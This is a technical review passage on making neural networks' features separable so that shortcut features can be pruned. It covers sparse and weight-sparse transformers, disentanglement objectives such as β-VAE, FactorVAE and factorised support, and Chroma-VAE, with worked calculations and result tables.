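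Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each text contains one of four equally common features, and each feature determines a different next token, A, B, C or D. Without the neuron, the model's best prediction gives each token a probability of ¼, for a loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Suppose the neuron fires only for A. A quarter of the time the model is certain and right, with no loss. The rest of the time it has to divide its prediction among three tokens, for a loss of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average is

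¾ · log₂ 3 ≈ 1.19 bits

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always narrows the answer to two tokens, so its loss is always log₂ 2 = 1 bit. This loss is lower, so training favours the polysemantic neuron, even though one neuron firing for two features involves no superposition of overlapping directions.

The squared error for the same predictions, which the paper does not calculate, shows why the choice of loss matters:

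| Neuron fires for | Cross-entropy (bits) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| A | 1.19 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 1.19 | 0.50 |

Squared error does not favor the shared neuron. With cross-entropy, the reduction in loss equals the entropy of the neuron's on-off signal, which is highest when the neuron fires half the time. A neuron for one rare feature almost never fires and so reduces the loss very little, while a neuron that combines several rare features reduces it more. If A made up half of the texts and the others a sixth each, a neuron for A alone would be best, leaving a loss of 0.79 bits compared with 0.87 for A and B together. Rare shortcuts are therefore likely to share a neuron, though a common one may get its own.

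Pruning the shared neuron in the example would leave the model predicting only C or D. If A were the unwanted feature, the model would lose B as well.

Bricken and colleagues conclude that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic. Their example doesn't support such a general conclusion, because it depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, one each for A, B and C, and D represented by all three being inactive, the loss is zero, so sharing neurons can't reduce it further. The example does show that forcing few neurons to be active at a time isn't enough by itself to make a model monosemantic.

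### Many neurons, few of them active

A later experiment combined strict sparsity with a much wider layer. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. In the hidden layer of each block, only the K largest activations survive and the rest become zero:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

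ReLU sets negative values to zero, and V_in and V_out are the weights into and out of the neurons. Each layer of the main model has 8,192 neurons, and at most eight are active for each token. Neurons that almost never fired were reset to prevent them from going permanently silent.

A language model described what activated each neuron and then used the description to sort 20 new passages into active and inactive. The neurons were rated by the accuracy of this sorting, which was 86.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 66.7% for an ordinary model with equally wide layers, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than width. The active passages were drawn in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, so this test, like the ratings of SoLU neurons, gives weak activations little weight.

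The ordinary model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse model needed eight times as many. Across 35 models, with M the width of the hidden layer relative to the model's main vector, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss was approximately

1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

According to this formula, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. This is a modest increase, but the formula comes from tiny models trained on very simple text.

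They also removed neurons to search for a *circuit*, a small set of units that can produce a behaviour by itself. Given the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. With only 11 neurons working across the five layers, it kept 95% of that probability. With those 11 set to zero and all the others working, it kept 20%, so other neurons also contributed to the prediction. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough, with a median of 12. These tests measure how much one prediction depends on a few neurons, but not what else the model loses without them.

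Korznikov and colleagues also used the same model to measure directly how ordinary networks mix features. They trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the model's sparse layers, which has 8,192 neurons. About 20 of the ordinary neurons accounted for 80% of the response to a typical sparse neuron's feature, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical ordinary neuron represented. One ordinary neuron combined many features, including words for parts of the body, verbs after "they" and expressions of time.

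Removing one feature from the ordinary layer could therefore mean pruning about 20 neurons that each serve about 150 features. Features that often occurred together also ended up on more similar sets of ordinary neurons. This is a problem for removing shortcuts, because a shortcut and the core feature usually occur together in the training data.

### Removing most of the connections

Limiting connections is another way to keep features apart. A unit with few inputs and outputs has fewer chances to take part in unrelated computations. Jermyn and colleagues tried a simple version, deleting connections at random before training, hoping to reduce the computation that wide layers need. The loss rose so much that ordinary layers did better for the same amount of computation.

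In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Training therefore determined which connections remained. All the weights could be nonzero at the start, and the number allowed fell gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A milder limit allowed a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

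To test how well sparsity separates abilities, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps or deletes each unit, searching for the smallest circuit that still solved the task. They fixed each deleted unit at its average activation. At the same task performance, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with similar prediction loss.

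Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, while freezing only the circuit's few units severely damaged that performance. Freezing the circuit is close to pruning an ability, and the resulting damage suggests that the model has no complete backup elsewhere. Both tests measured performance only on the circuit's own task, so they provide little evidence about collateral damage.

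To close quoted strings, the model Gao and colleagues studied uses two neurons and one attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and closing strings uses nine of them. The other 32 could serve other purposes. Some of the units Gao and colleagues examined had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

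Another circuit shows how a shortcut might be found without anyone guessing it beforehand or labelling examples of it. To decide whether a list in a program is nested inside another list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised from the circuit that a long list would dilute this average. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Pruning the circuit wouldn't repair the model, though, because this averaging is how it recognises nesting.

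The bracket circuit was also partly duplicated. Two successive attention layers wrote almost the same signal to the same channel, and the researchers could substitute a rescaled version of the first layer's contribution for the second's with little loss in performance. Pruning only one of the two contributions would leave much of the feature in place.

Freezing units at their average is a fairly weak test of whether a circuit explains the behaviour. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which each supposedly irrelevant unit takes values from other texts chosen at random. Drori discusses weight-sparse models in a 2026 post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

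The main obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little when zeros are scattered among them. Gao and colleagues think such models will probably never match the most capable ordinary ones.

Among sparse models of the same total size, having fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in November 2026 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as an open problem.

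One possible way to avoid training a large sparse model is to train a small one alongside an existing ordinary model, with linear maps that translate between their activations. Gao and colleagues changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second edit, meant to make the model predict a colon at the end of a line, worked less well. Both edits changed a feature's value for a particular input, which is easier than removing the feature permanently.

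If most of a network's connections are gone, each remaining one might be a removable unit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed in a collection of texts. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

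Each rule was tested by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only where the rule applied. For the rule to pass, this had to undo at least 75% of the increase in loss, while restoring the weight only where the rule didn't apply had to undo at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of all tokens. This test is stricter than looking at strong activations because it checks where removing the weight raises the loss and where it doesn't.

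On new text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably. The figure was 9.6% for a sparse model by Drori, 1.5% for an ordinary model of the same design, and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed.

One neuron that seemed to detect numbers had nine nonzero input weights, several of which mattered for numbers of a particular length. Cutting one weight might therefore remove only part of a neuron's function. But most weights had no such rule, partly because the rules could describe only nearby tokens, not meaning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also drew their new text from the same source as the old, so they don't know whether the rules would hold where a shortcut stops predicting the right answer.

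### Whether monosemantic units help or harm performance

Researchers disagree about whether monosemantic neurons are desirable, even apart from pruning. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) propose that larger models perform better partly because they have relatively fewer such neurons. They switched off a neuron that responded to French in Pythia models of three sizes. The loss rose mainly on French text, as expected for a monosemantic neuron, but rose less in the larger models.

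This is weak evidence that such neurons are harmful. A larger model may have more neurons for French, each contributing less, just as Elhage and colleagues found that broad features split into finer ones in larger SoLU models.

Wang and colleagues also built a training module that discourages monosemantic neurons, and they report that it worked well on language, image and physics tasks. It identifies the neurons by how far an activation *z* lies from the neuron's average:

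φ = (z − average)² / variance

The score is high when a usually quiet neuron responds strongly, even if the neuron responds to two unrelated rare features. As with class selectivity, a penalty on this score also affects neurons that aren't monosemantic, so better performance can't show that monosemanticity was the problem.

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, a 2024 reply to Wang and colleagues, disputes their hypothesis. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, summarises the reply's result as a positive correlation between monosemanticity and model capacity, and describes the question as unsettled. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) also rejects the idea that monosemanticity must reduce accuracy. In its experiments, models using monosemantic features did better than models using polysemantic ones when inputs or labels were noisy, examples were few, or the test data came from a different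 source than the training data.

These results seem to conflict partly because the networks were tested on different kinds of data. Leavitt and Morcos used images like those in training, where a shortcut still works and relying on it helps accuracy. *Beyond Interpretability* included data from other sources, where a shortcut may fail. Network size probably matters too. In the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues, monosemantic networks did slightly worse when neurons were somewhat scarce and better when there were more neurons than features, and Korznikov and colleagues needed eight times as many neurons to keep the same loss.

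Wang and colleagues' module also aims to keep the output accurate when a neuron is switched off, so that no feature depends on a single neuron. If it succeeds, shortcuts will be spread across neurons like every other feature, and pruning one neuron will hardly affect them.

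## Disentanglement objectives when the shortcut is correlated with the label

Sparsity penalties limit how many units are active at once. Disentanglement objectives instead make the units statistically independent, in the hope that each feature, or *factor of variation*, will have its own latent dimension. Pruning the dimension for an object's colour in a photograph should then remove the colour but leave the object's size and position unchanged.

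Most of these methods need no labels, so they are attractive for shortcuts that nobody has noticed. However, they assume that features vary independently in the training data, and a shortcut is correlated with the core feature.

### The β-VAE objective

Most of the methods build on the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. For each latent dimension, an encoder turns the image *x* into a mean μ and a variance σ². The network draws a random value from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the image from the resulting vector *z*. Training maximises

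E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a β-VAE has a larger β. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for one image, and p(z) is a fixed *prior*, usually a standard normal distribution with independent dimensions. The KL divergence measures how far the first is from the second. Each dimension contributes

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

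This term is zero if μ = 0 and σ² = 1 for every image, but then the dimension is pure noise. To pass information to the decoder, the encoder has to vary the mean with the image, which makes the term positive.

Averaged over all the images, the KL term splits into two parts:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z) is the distribution of latent vectors over the whole dataset. The second part favours independent dimensions because the prior's dimensions are independent. The first part is the mutual information between the image and the latent vector, so a large β also penalises the network for keeping any information about the image.

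If the encoder and decoder are both linear and the decoder's noise variance is fixed at *v*, the network keeps only the directions in which the images' variance exceeds β*v*, and it reconstructs each of these with an average squared error of β*v*. With *v* = 0.1, raising β from 1 to 4 raises the error in each kept direction from 0.1 to 0.4. At β = 4, the latent dimensions no longer encode a faint shadow with a variance of 0.3, but they still encode a crisp marker with a variance of 1.

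Two later methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, try to avoid this cost by penalising only the dependence between dimensions. They can be written as an ordinary VAE objective minus

γ · KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d))

This divergence is the *total correlation*, which is zero only if the dimensions are independent. FactorVAE estimates it with a second network trained to distinguish real latent vectors from vectors whose coordinates come from different images. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018) introduced β-TCVAE, which estimates it without an extra network.

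This penalty should help with removal because a second copy of a feature makes the units that carry it dependent. In the earlier layer with u₁ = c + s and u₂ = s, both units respond to the marker, so the penalty is positive and training should remove the marker from one of them. Unlike whitening, the penalty also covers dependence between uncorrelated dimensions.

### Why independence does not identify the features

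Even independent dimensions can mix features. If two independent features each follow a standard normal distribution, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two mixtures that are also independent and standard normal. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the same problem arises for any independent features with a continuous distribution.

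The proof reduces the general case to one with normally distributed features. It transforms each feature separately, replacing each value with its percentile and then with the normal value at that percentile. It then applies a rotation or reflection that mixes every feature into every dimension, and reverses the first transformation. The new dimensions have the same joint distribution as the original features, but each one depends on all of them. A decoder that first undoes these steps will generate exactly the same images.

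There are infinitely many such mixtures, and the images alone are not enough to identify the right one. Concept whitening solves the same problem with labelled examples. Without labels, the outcome depends on whether the *inductive biases* (the preferences built into the architecture and training) suit the data.

To test how well these biases work in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They compared six methods, including the three above, on seven sets of simple images with known features. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random starting points for each strength. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random starting point, so models with poor settings often scored higher than models with good ones.

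Reconstruction error and other label-free measures did not reliably identify the runs that disentangled well. Choosing settings by their score on another dataset did at least as well as a random choice 59.3% of the time. Someone who wanted to prune a shortcut would therefore need labels to find which run, if any, encoded it in a separate dimension.

The penalties also act on randomly drawn latent values, whereas researchers usually take the means μ as the representation. Stronger penalties generally made the drawn values less correlated, as intended, but for most methods the means became more correlated.

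### What happens to a correlated pair

In all the datasets Locatello and colleagues used, the known features varied independently. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, changed this for one pair of features at a time. They used Shapes3D (a coloured object in a room), dSprites (a flat shape) and MPI3D (a robot arm), and drew training images with probability

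p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

The constant α matches the scales of the two features, and σ sets how far they can deviate from a straight line, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. At σ = 0.2, large objects in Shapes3D almost never appeared with a small viewing angle.

Träuble and colleagues trained the same six methods, using six settings per method and five random starts per setting, which gave 180 models for each dataset and correlation strength. They trained a classifier to predict each feature from the latent dimensions and recorded how much it relied on each dimension. Their entanglement score for two features is higher when their classifiers rely more on the same dimensions.

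| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The correlated pair became more entangled in every dataset, though much more in Shapes3D than in the others. Two other versions of Shapes3D, in which the object's colour was correlated with its size or with the viewing angle, scored 0.29 and 0.25 at σ = 0.2. The standard disentanglement scores showed no clear trend, partly because they average over all the features. A model can therefore score well overall even when the pair that matters for removing a shortcut is entangled.

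In the Shapes3D models trained with strongly correlated size and angle, one latent dimension typically followed the direction in which both increased, and another followed the perpendicular direction. These dimensions correspond to the units u₁ = c + s and u₂ = c − s in the first worked example, where pruning either unit left the marker in place.

A plausible reason is that the encoder adds independent noise to each dimension. Träuble and colleagues cite a theoretical result that this noise biases VAEs towards the principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most and least. If two features are equally strong and positively correlated, these directions are their sum and difference.

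The linear calculation suggests that a larger β can make the marker and the disease harder to separate. The following example is an illustration, not an experiment from the paper. If the marker and the disease affect the image equally and have a correlation of 0.8, their scaled sum has a variance of 1.8 and their scaled difference a variance of 0.2. With *v* = 0.1, an ordinary VAE keeps both. With β = 4, the threshold is 0.4, so the network drops the difference, the only component that distinguishes the marker from the disease. Pruning or retraining the readout cannot then separate them.

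Träuble and colleagues also proved that the basic VAE objective favours entanglement when features are correlated. The prior's dimensions are independent, so a model with one feature per dimension generates combinations of features as if they were independent. It therefore assigns too much probability to images that are rare in the training data, and a model that mixes the features can fit the data better.

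In the X-ray example, suppose the marker and the disease agree in 90% of images and each is present in half. Their mutual information is then about 0.53 bits, and a model that keeps them in separate, independent dimensions fits the data worse by at least that much per image. At 99% agreement, this minimum penalty rises to about 0.92 bits, so the pressure to mix the features grows as the shortcut becomes more reliable.

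### How far labels repaired the damage

The entangled models seem to have kept both features, but in directions that did not line up with the latent axes. The best Shapes3D model could reconstruct combinations of size and angle it had not seen in training, and the latent vectors for these combinations extended the pattern formed by the training images in a regular way.

Träuble and colleagues therefore used a few labels to find the two entangled dimensions and replaced them with predictions of the two features. With linear regression and 100 labelled images, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the scores were 0.15 and 0.10. Uncorrelated pairs scored about 0.08.

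Linear regression failed in some models, either because the correlation had spread beyond two dimensions or because a feature such as colour has no natural order. A small nonlinear network trained with 1,000 labels reduced the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and viewing angle only from 0.25 to 0.20. Its labelled images came from a distribution in which the features were independent. A hospital would similarly need to know about the marker and collect enough X-rays in which either the marker or the disease appears without the other.

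Training on pairs of images worked better than adding labels afterwards. Träuble and colleagues trained β-VAEs on pairs that differed in only one feature, without telling the network which one. The training encouraged the network to give both images the same latent values for every other feature. The models often reached perfect disentanglement scores, even though the correlation was still present in the pairs.

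Such pairs are harder to collect for a hospital's marker. Size and angle have several levels, so either can change slightly without breaking the correlation. A marker is either present or absent, so if two X-rays differ in the marker, one of them must show the unusual combination of marker and label. Someone could add markers to images digitally, but only after noticing that they matter.

### Why shortcuts are usually the correlated case

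In the training data, a shortcut predicts the label, so it is correlated with the core feature that determines the label. An objective that works only for independent features is therefore most likely to fail on the features someone would want to remove.

Labelling both features does not solve this if training still requires independence. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, using two noisy measurements of features whose correlation was 0.8. They gave each feature its own latent dimension and calculated the best linear predictions under three objectives.

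| Training objective | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Labels and independent dimensions | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Labels and conditionally independent dimensions | 90.9% | 90.9% |

When trained only on labels, the model used each measurement to correct noise in the other, which stopped helping when the correlation disappeared. Requiring the dimensions to be independent made the predictions much worse, even on the training distribution. If two features share information and their dimensions share none, at least one dimension must lack some information about its own feature.

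Funke and colleagues instead require the dimensions to be independent once the value of either feature is known:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0

Among pneumonia patients, for example, the disease dimension should be independent of the marker dimension. Separate axes for *c* and *s* satisfy this condition, but the whitened axes in the earlier example violate it, since the second axis is 0.33 for pneumonia patients with the marker and 3 for those without it.

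During training, the conditional method takes examples with the same value of one feature and shuffles the other dimensions among them. A second network is trained to distinguish the shuffled vectors from the real ones, and the encoder is trained to make them indistinguishable. On photographs of faces where most men smiled and most women did not, a classifier trained only on labels failed to recognise 49% of the non-smiling men. The conditional method reduced this to 25%.

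The method needs categorical labels for at least some examples, and somebody has to decide which correlations the model should ignore. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) examines another problem, which arises when a broad label covers several unlabelled subtypes. Suppose "pneumonia" includes two forms of the disease, and one is more common at the hospital that prints the marker. The form and the marker are then correlated within the pneumonia group, so enforcing conditional independence can erase information about the form.

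### Requiring every combination to be possible

In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) replace independence with a weaker condition that needs no labels. They require only that every combination of the dimensions' individual values can occur, however rarely. The set of combinations that occur is the *support* of the distribution, and a support that includes every combination is *factorised*.

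Unlike whitening, the condition can distinguish the aligned units in the X-ray example from the mixed ones. The marker and the disease each take the values −1 and 1, and all four combinations occur, although two of them make up only 5% of the data each. The mixed units c + s and c − s each take the values −2, 0 and 2, but only four of the nine possible combinations occur, because whenever one unit is 2 or −2, the other is 0.

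To turn the condition into a loss, Roth and colleagues take a batch of latent vectors and form every combination of the values in each pair of dimensions. For each pair, they find the combination whose nearest real vector is farthest away. That distance is a *Hausdorff distance*, which is 0 for the aligned units in the example and 2 for the mixed ones. The loss adds up these distances over all pairs. A reconstruction loss prevents the encoder from mapping every image to the same point.

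The models were trained on images with correlated features and tested on images with uncorrelated features. The table gives results for Shapes3D, using a score that reaches 100 when each dimension predicts only one feature.

| Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One feature correlated with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
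| β-VAE with factorised support | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |

The new loss helped throughout, but scores still fell steeply as more features became correlated. The robot-arm images were harder, and even with the new loss the score was 32.8 without correlation and 14.3 with three correlated pairs. The best models for these images used β = 0, meaning no pressure towards independence. In further tests on correlated Shapes3D images, raising β made disentanglement worse.

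The condition does not help if the unusual combinations never occur. The biographies used to test SHIFT included only male professors and female nurses, so a single unit could represent both profession and gender without violating the condition. A single unit could likewise represent both the label and an unlabelled shortcut that always accompanies it.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) also drops the independence assumption. It trains a network so that combining parts of different images' latent vectors gives another valid image. When one, two or three pairs of Shapes3D features were correlated, the same kind of disentanglement score fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, a much smaller drop than Roth and colleagues found. However, the test covered only these simple images.

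High disentanglement scores do not guarantee that changing one unit will leave other features unchanged. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and varied the correlation between pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and a science topic. Most SAE directions predicted only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over about ten directions.

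They then turned up the direction that best matched each concept, to as much as five times its usual maximum, and measured the effect on all the concepts. The change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the others averaged between 0.25 and 0.84 for every type of SAE they reported, so the unintended changes added up to more than the intended one. Pruning a direction is less harsh than this, so it might cause smaller unintended changes.

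### Splitting the latent space in medical images

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested several objectives by training networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. A fixed pairing between diagnosis and patient sex held in 95% of the training images. The encoder produced four latent dimensions. One classifier predicted the diagnosis from the first two, and another predicted sex from the other two. The predicted diagnosis therefore never depended directly on the sex dimensions, which has the same effect as pruning them from the diagnosis classifier's input.

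They tested diagnosis prediction on images in which the correlation between sex and diagnosis was reversed. To measure leakage, they tried to predict sex from the diagnosis dimensions on a balanced set, where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Training | Diagnosis, correlation reversed (AUC) | Sex predicted from diagnosis dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 67% |
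| Distance-correlation penalty | 49 | 76% |
| Distance-correlation penalty and rebalancing | 85 | 54% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 85 | 52% |

*Rebalancing* means showing the network the rare combinations more often, so that diagnosis and sex are no longer correlated during training. *Distance correlation* measures any dependence between two sets of dimensions and is zero only if they are independent. Penalising it hardly helped on the original data, which is consistent with Funke and colleagues' argument. After rebalancing, the features were independent, and the same penalty removed almost all of the leakage without reducing the AUC.

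Rebalancing alone left much of the information about sex in the diagnosis dimensions, where a retrained readout could use it, even though the diagnosis results would have made rebalancing look sufficient.

The mutual-information penalty worked without rebalancing, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. It may have worked partly because it only discourages dependence and does not have to eliminate it. The method also needed extra training for the network that estimates the mutual information. Every network in the table, including the one with no countermeasure, learned from labels for sex. All the countermeasures depend on such labels, so they offer no protection against an unlabelled shortcut.

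Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, try to do without such labels. Their method needs only the task's broad category, such as "bird" for distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds. CLIP, an existing model that matches images with text, indicates which regions of an image show a bird. Training divides the latent dimensions of a β-VAE into a relevant part, meant to draw on those regions, and an irrelevant part, meant to draw on the rest. A separate classifier learns to predict the label from each part, but only the classifier for the relevant part is used after training.

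Liu and colleagues report that this method clearly outperformed strong alternatives on several image datasets, especially when some combinations of bird and background were missing from training. So a shortcut in the background can end up in the discarded dimensions without anyone naming it. The method would treat a shortcut on the bird itself as relevant and keep it.

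## Chroma-VAE: confining a shortcut to a few latent dimensions and discarding them

*Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) selects the latent dimensions to discard using what a classifier learns most readily, whereas Liu and colleagues selected them by the image region each dimension drew on. A first classifier confines the shortcut to one part of a VAE's latent space, and a second classifier learns only from the other part. The method needs no labels for the shortcut. It is named after chromatography, which separates the components of a chemical mixture.

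### One decoder and two classifiers

The latent vector has two parts, z = (z₁, z₂). In the first stage, an encoder, a decoder and a classifier C₁ train together to minimise

−(VAE objective) + λ · cross-entropy(y, C₁(μ₁))

The VAE objective is the standard one with β = 1, μ₁ is the encoder's mean for z₁, *y* is the label, and λ weights the classification loss.

C₁ takes only z₁ as input, so the classification loss shapes only z₁, while the reconstruction loss shapes both z₁ and z₂ because the decoder uses both. If a hospital's marker predicts the diagnosis, the classification loss pushes the encoder to put the marker in z₁. The encoder could also store a copy in z₂. But the decoder already gets the marker from z₁, so a copy would increase the KL term and hardly improve the reconstruction, which is probably why most of the marker stays out of z₂.

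In the second stage, Yang and colleagues freeze the encoder, discard C₁ and train a new classifier on z₂ alone. For this classifier, leaving out z₁ has the same effect as pruning it. The labels did not shape z₂, which holds whatever else the decoder needs to reconstruct the image. On an X-ray, that should include the cloudy patch on the lung.

The researchers check what each part contains by replacing the other part with random noise and decoding the result. If the split has worked, images decoded with the original z₁ all show the shortcut but otherwise vary, while images decoded with the original z₂ resemble the original image but may or may not show the shortcut.

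### A shortcut as the cheapest predictive code

The method assumes that a shortcut takes little information to encode and predicts the label well, so a network with limited capacity will encode it first. Yang and colleagues looked for evidence of this in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They pasted a 10-by-10-pixel blue square onto 90% of the photographs of blond people and trained an ordinary classifier to recognise blond hair. Then they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the photographs from the classifier's hidden layer. The decoder reproduced the square sharply but drew much the same face for every photograph that had one, because the classifier had kept the square and lost most of the other information.

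They also trained classifiers with 4, 32 and 128 units in the hidden layer and mapped which regions of a photograph contributed to the prediction. The smaller the layer, the more the prediction depended on the square. The maps cover only one photograph, so they illustrate the premise more than they measure it.

The split worked fairly well on this task. When Yang and colleagues moved the square to everyone who was not blond, an ordinary classifier got 4.5% right and the z₂ classifier got 87.2%. A reference classifier that did not depend on the square got 92.1%. They infer from the gap between the z₂ and reference classifiers that z₁ had also encoded some useful features.

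Which feature is cheapest also depends on how much data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression and give a model the total cost

L + N · (average loss per example, in bits)

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model and N is the number of training examples. They estimate L from how slowly a network learns the feature, which is a different kind of cost from the space a feature takes up in a hidden layer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule using the marker takes 100 bits and leaves a loss of 0.47 bits per X-ray, while a rule using the disease takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.20. The marker is the cheaper choice up to about 3,300 X-rays, and the disease beyond that.

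Marty and colleagues compared the predicted switching points with the points at which real networks changed from one feature to another, and found a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments on coloured digits.

### Coloured digits

The main demonstration uses ColoredMNIST, in which the task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and in training the colour matches the label 90% of the time. In the reversed test set, the colour usually matches the wrong label. A classifier that uses only the digit can expect at most 75% accuracy on either set.

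| Classifier | Colour as in training | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.8% | 17.8% |
| VAE trained without labels, then a classifier | 89.7% | 11.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Network trained on black-and-white digits | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| Chroma-VAE, z₁ | 89.0% | 14.5% |
| Chroma-VAE, z₂ | 72.5% | 72.4% |

*Just Train Twice* is an earlier method that trains a network briefly and then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

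A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why colour goes to z₁. Let *d* be +1 or −1 for the digit's class and *s* the same for the colour. They agree with the label 75% and 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, so the log-odds of the label are

ln(3) · d + ln(9) · s ≈ 1.10d + 2.20s

The colour has twice the weight of the digit, so the best classifier for the training data follows the colour whenever they disagree. It is 90% accurate in training and 10% accurate when the colour is reversed. Knowing the colour reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.47, and also knowing the digit reduces it only to 0.40. Training C₁ therefore strongly favours putting the colour in z₁ and only weakly favours adding the digit. Yang and colleagues found both in z₁ when it was larger.

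In the table, the network trained on black-and-white digits did worse than the z₂ classifier, even though it had no colour to rely on. The best z₂ classifier was a *k-nearest-neighbour* classifier, which finds the training images with the most similar latent vectors and takes a vote among their labels. Voting among many neighbours averages out the randomly flipped labels, whereas a neural network can memorise them. Part of the 72.4% may therefore come from using a classifier that suits noisy labels.

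The nearest-neighbour classifier may also hide what remains of the shortcut. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) report that Chroma-VAE's robustness largely disappears when logistic regression or a small neural network replaces this classifier, but they give no figures. They attribute the loss to the shortcut still being in z₂ on a smaller scale.

If z₂ contains *d* and 0.1*s*, the squared distance between two images is 4 when they differ only in digit class and 0.04 when they differ only in colour. An image's nearest neighbours therefore share its digit class but can have either colour. Logistic regression can undo the scaling by giving 0.1*s* a weight of 22, which recovers 1.10*d* + 2.20*s* exactly.

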